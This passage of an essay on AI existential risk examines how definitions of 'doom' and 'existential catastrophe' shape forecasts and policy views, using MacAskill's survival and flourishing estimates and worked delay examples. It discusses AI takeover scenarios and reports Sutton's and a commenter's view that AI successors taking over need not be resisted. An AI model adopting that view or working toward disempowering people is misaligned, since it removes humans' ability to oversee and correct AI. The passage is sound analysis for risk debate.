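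It also matters whose belief a statement describes. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but he gave the 10% figure only as his own view. Another current Anthropic employee publicly agreed with Coxon but may not share Hubinger's number.

Even a carefully reported figure may be only one of several a person holds. Wikipedia's table gives two for Hinton, over 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after taking everything into account, including other people's views. He could give both for the same outcome and deadline. In August 2026, he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

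## When the choice of definition is itself the disagreement

Some people keep arguing about what "doom" or "existential risk" should mean even after everyone involved has explained their own definition. They do this instead of using separate words because they expect the choice of word to affect what people do about AI.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili, and Oscar says it is spicy while Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and there is probably no fact about exactly where "spicy" begins, so each may be saying something true by their own standard. They argue anyway because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree to call a dish spicy, and Callie wants to add more.

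When a newcomer asks who counts as tall in a particular country, they are asking how people there use the word, which someone can look up. Oscar and Callie are each proposing a standard, so looking up how people use the word won't settle their disagreement.

Plunkett and Sundell also discuss a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. The speakers knew how fast the horse was and which races he had won. In Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, the speakers disagreed about what the word "athlete" should cover, and probably cared because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

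These disputes are substantive by Chalmers's test. If Oscar and Callie stopped using the word "spicy", they would still disagree about whether to add spice. Similarly, Alice and Bob would still disagree about whether to build AI.

Alternatively, people in such disputes may mean the same thing by a term but disagree about what it applies to. Two people might both use "existential catastrophe" to mean the loss of whatever matters most about humanity's future, but disagree about what matters most. Either way, using separate words would make their forecasts clearer without ending the argument.

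### What should "existential" mean?

The readers who objected to Nesov's broad use of "existential" were partly negotiating in this way. The one who compared existential risks to existential wars also argued that almost nobody worries about humanity's far-off potential, and that people judge the future against what they have now, so they would find it disappointing never to get other galaxies but disastrous to be killed. This reader thought Bostrom had been wrong to put both in one category. Someone on the same side commented that most people who use the term no longer mean what Bostrom meant, just as people now use "meme" in a sense Richard Dawkins didn't intend when he coined it.

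Nesov drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that few people think about the far future. He argued that this is a good reason to keep a term that reminds them of it, especially while companies are making decisions that could settle who gets most of the universe. He also argued that the galaxies are ours to lose, because humanity is the only intelligent species in the region that we know of, and nobody else is in a position to take them until somebody builds AGI.

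Another objection was that humanity might never settle other galaxies even without AGI, perhaps because it decided the project cost too much. It would be strange to call people doomed if they were flourishing and had chosen not to expand. A defender of the broad term replied that total utilitarians need some name for humanity's failure to achieve its potential, though Bostrom might have picked a better one.

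Everyone in this exchange could have reported their forecasts using "existential₁" for extinction and "existential₂" for Bostrom's category. But people also use the word to say which problems are most urgent. A policy might save everyone's life but leave nearly all of the universe to AI systems with no worthwhile aims. That policy would have dealt with the existential risk if "existential" means a threat to people's existence, but the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Someone who wants governments to keep working on the problem after preventing extinction therefore has a reason to defend the broad meaning.

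One reader suggested that the definitions diverged because the people using them changed. Those who first worked on existential risk had unusually low discount rates, meaning they valued benefits in the distant future nearly as much as benefits today. After ChatGPT made the subject popular, people with higher discount rates joined in and used the terms differently. This is plausible, but the reader offered no data for it.

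### How much loss is drastic?

People who accept Bostrom's definition can still disagree about the word "drastically", since he doesn't say how much potential humanity must lose. Greaves would accept 50% or 90% as the threshold, but one of Nesov's readers requires a loss of more than 99.999%. This reader thinks a future with only 1% of the possible value could still be astonishingly good, and doesn't want to call it a catastrophe just because a better one was possible.

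Applying any of these thresholds requires saying what it means for one future to be half as good as another. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines this using gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

The same method works for smaller fractions. Suppose someone says that a comfortable human civilization confined to the solar system would have one part in 100,000 of the value of the best future. They must then accept that a gamble with a 1-in-50,000 chance of the best future, and extinction otherwise, would be better than the comfortable civilization. Many people would find that gamble appalling. They must either think the comfortable future has a much larger share of the possible value or deny that values can be compared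 in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views deny this. So two people can agree on a threshold of 99.999% and still disagree about whether a given future meets it.

The reader with the strict threshold also proposed an absolute measure, which counts a future as extremely bad compared with what was possible if it contains no more value than a trillion lives as good as those of the happiest billion people in 2024. If ten billion people per century lived that well in the solar system, they would pass this mark in 10,000 years, and Nesov's example of people keeping only the solar system would not count as extremely bad. But if value is proportional to resources, humanity would have lost far more than 99.999% of the possible value, because the reachable universe contains billions of galaxies. The same future would therefore count as extremely bad under the reader's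 strict threshold.

Percentages can also make a future sound worse than it would be to live in. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value must be barren or hollow. Even today's world with all the harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future.

The threshold would matter much less if every likely future were either extremely good or almost worthless, because thresholds of 50% and 99% would then pick out nearly the same futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons to expect this split, including the idea that any surviving society will eventually converge on a near-best form, and finds them inadequate. If that is right, many possible futures lie in between, and the choice of threshold can greatly change a forecast.

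### MacAskill's low risk of catastrophe and disappointing future

The philosopher William MacAskill's views show how large the change can be. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". He says he has elsewhere put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, "though it depends on what exactly you mean by that". He acknowledges that these figures make him an optimist by the standards of people who work on the subject. But he also expects humanity to ruin the future even if alignment goes well.

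MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, explains this by separating surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding a near-total loss of the future's value this century. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* says that a future in which a "valueless superintelligence" disempowers people without killing them counts as a failure to survive. Flourishing is the average value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. MacAskill says his views are close to a chance of survival above 80% and a flourishing figure below 10%.

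He works out what each problem would be worth solving if the figures were exactly 80% and 10%:

- Guaranteeing survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future with 10% of the best value. The gain is 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible future.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100%, with an 80% chance of survival. The gain is 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as large.

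MacAskill claims only that improving flourishing and improving survival have roughly similar priority, and he thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve. He doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to prevent catastrophes.

MacAskill's probability of existential catastrophe depends heavily on how much value must be lost for a future to count as one. He uses the term for a near-total loss of value, so his figure for all causes is below 20%. Suppose the term instead covered any future with less than half of the best feasible value. If the average surviving future has less than 10% of that value, and none is worse than nothing, then fewer than one in five can reach the halfway mark, because otherwise the average would be at least 10%. More than 80% of all futures would therefore count as catastrophes, without any change in what he expects.

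The blogger Bentham's Bulldog holds a similar mix of views. He gives a 2.6% chance to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% to people using AI in other ways that lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. But he thinks disappointing futures are a larger source of lost value than extinction. Someone who heard only the 2.6% might not guess that he expects so much of the future's value to be lost.

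### Optimists who expect AI to take over

"Takeover is likely, but I am an optimist" can also be a claim about who ought to run the future. Disempowerment is much less bad if the AI systems in charge build a good future. Carlsmith thinks that outcome is unlikely, but some people think it is likely enough to welcome AI successors.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through rewards, is among them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves and warned against keeping them in an inferior position. He suggested that they might eventually become humanity's "successors". In his view, people shouldn't resist the rise of AI.

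A participant in the discussion under Nesov's essay thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people would, and hoped the systems would be very cooperative with people. They said they were concerned about doom but, to a first approximation, not about existential risk. They may agree with Nesov about how likely AI systems are to end up with nearly everything, but they don't regard that outcome as a loss.

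The reply in the thread was that AI systems have no lasting advantage in competence, because people could also grow far more capable given time, and that the first AGIs might not inherit the universe. If nobody has worked out how to align superintelligence, somebody could build one that pushes aside both humanity and those early systems. Someone who welcomes AI successors therefore needs to ask which AI systems will win, since a cooperative early system is poor evidence that later ones will cooperate.

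That part of the disagreement is factual, and so is the question of whether AI systems would have good aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if the systems converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. But even if everyone agreed that these AI successors would be wise and happy, some people would still object because they want humans, including their own descendants, to have a future. Others would see no reason to prefer one kind of worthwhile mind to another. Neither better forecasts nor a definition of "takeover" would settle this disagreement.

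Consent is a further issue. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He is criticizing plans to build it quickly for people's benefit, but the objection applies at least as strongly to plans to replace them. A person could consider AIs worthy successors and still think it wrong to impose them on people who had refused.

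### Agreeing on every probability and disagreeing about delay

Suppose Carol and Dan agree on every forecast about AI. Both think that if companies build superintelligence now, there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover and a 25% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction, so the chance of extinction by this route is 10%. Both also think waiting ten years for more safety research would cut the chance of takeover to 30%. If a takeover still had a 25% chance of leading to extinction, the chance of extinction would fall to 7.5%.

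To keep the example simple, they also assume that superintelligence would immediately end deaths from disease, aging and accidents in every future where humanity survives, including those where AI systems are in charge. Until it arrives, about 170,000 people die every day. They ignore births and every other danger to humanity.

Carol counts only deaths among people now alive. Without a delay, superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion of them, or 800 million expected deaths. With a ten-year delay, about 620 million of them die of ordinary causes first, and the remaining 7.4 billion then face a 7.5% chance of extinction. That adds about 550 million expected deaths, for a total of roughly 1.17 billion, so Carol opposes the delay.

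Dan counts the whole future. He thinks a takeover would destroy nearly all of its value whether or not people survived, and he gives a future without a takeover full value. The average value of the future is therefore 60% of the maximum if companies build now and 70% if they wait. If the future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would take up only a hundred-millionth of it, so Dan supports the delay.

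| | AI takeover | Extinction | Carol's expected deaths | Dan's average value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40% | 10% | 800 million | 60% |
| Wait ten years | 30% | 7.5% | 1.17 billion | 70% |

Carol cares enough about safety to accept a ten-year delay if it cut the chance of takeover from 40% to below about 10%, or a one-year delay if it cut the chance to below about 37%. Dan would accept either delay for a far smaller improvement. If they argued about whether AI "dooms" humanity, they could define the word, compare every number in the table except those in the last two columns, and find no disagreement, but they would still vote differently on a ten-year pause.

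Bostrom's work shows how much depends on whose interests count. In 2003, he argued that standard utilitarians, who count everyone who might ever live, should put all their effort into raising the probability that humanity eventually settles space. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible happy lives, but for them a small increase in that probability is worth more than getting there sooner.

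Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

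(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research makes progress, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting future years of life also tends to lengthen it. He leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work.

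Häggström objects that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first. He also points out that living people care about more than their own well-being. Häggström himself cares about future generations, and Bostrom's model leaves that preference out. He suspects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Carol could therefore consider only people now alive and still support a delay, if she went by what they want instead of how many of them would die.

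### Does the death toll after a takeover matter?

Greenblatt argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that his estimates shouldn't change most people's decisions much. He says that on "typical worldviews" it should make little difference whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because even a takeover that spares people would leave them disempowered and would probably make the future much less good.

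This is true for Dan. He gives every takeover a value close to zero, so his averages stay at 60% and 70% whatever happens to the survivors, and he supports the delay in every case.

It isn't true for Carol. In the next table, the chance of takeover is still 40% now and 30% after ten years, and only the chance that a takeover leads to extinction changes.

| Chance of extinction after a takeover | Carol's expected deaths if they build now | Carol's expected deaths if they wait | Carol's choice |
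|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 320 million | 840 million | Build now |
| 25% | 800 million | 1.17 billion | Build now |
| 90% | 2.88 billion | 2.61 billion | Wait |

Carol changes her mind when the chance of extinction after a takeover reaches about 63%. If she raised her estimate from Greenblatt's 25% to 50%, she would still want to build now, but raising it from 10% to 90% would reverse her decision.

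Greenblatt's claim can also fail for someone who counts the whole future but expects AI rulers to create a good one if they let people live. Suppose Erin gives full value to every future in which humanity survives the arrival of AI, with or without a takeover, and none to extinction. Suppose waiting ten years also brings a 5% chance of some other disaster that destroys the future. If 25% of takeovers end in extinction, building now gives her an average of 90% of the maximum value and waiting gives her about 88%, so she would build now. If 90% of takeovers end in extinction, building now gives her 64% and waiting gives her about 69%, so she would wait. Dan would wait in both cases, because waiting gives him 66.5% even with the added 5% risk, and building now gives him 60%. Erin and Dan care equally about the distant future, but only Erin's choice depends on how likely a takeover is to end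 in extinction.
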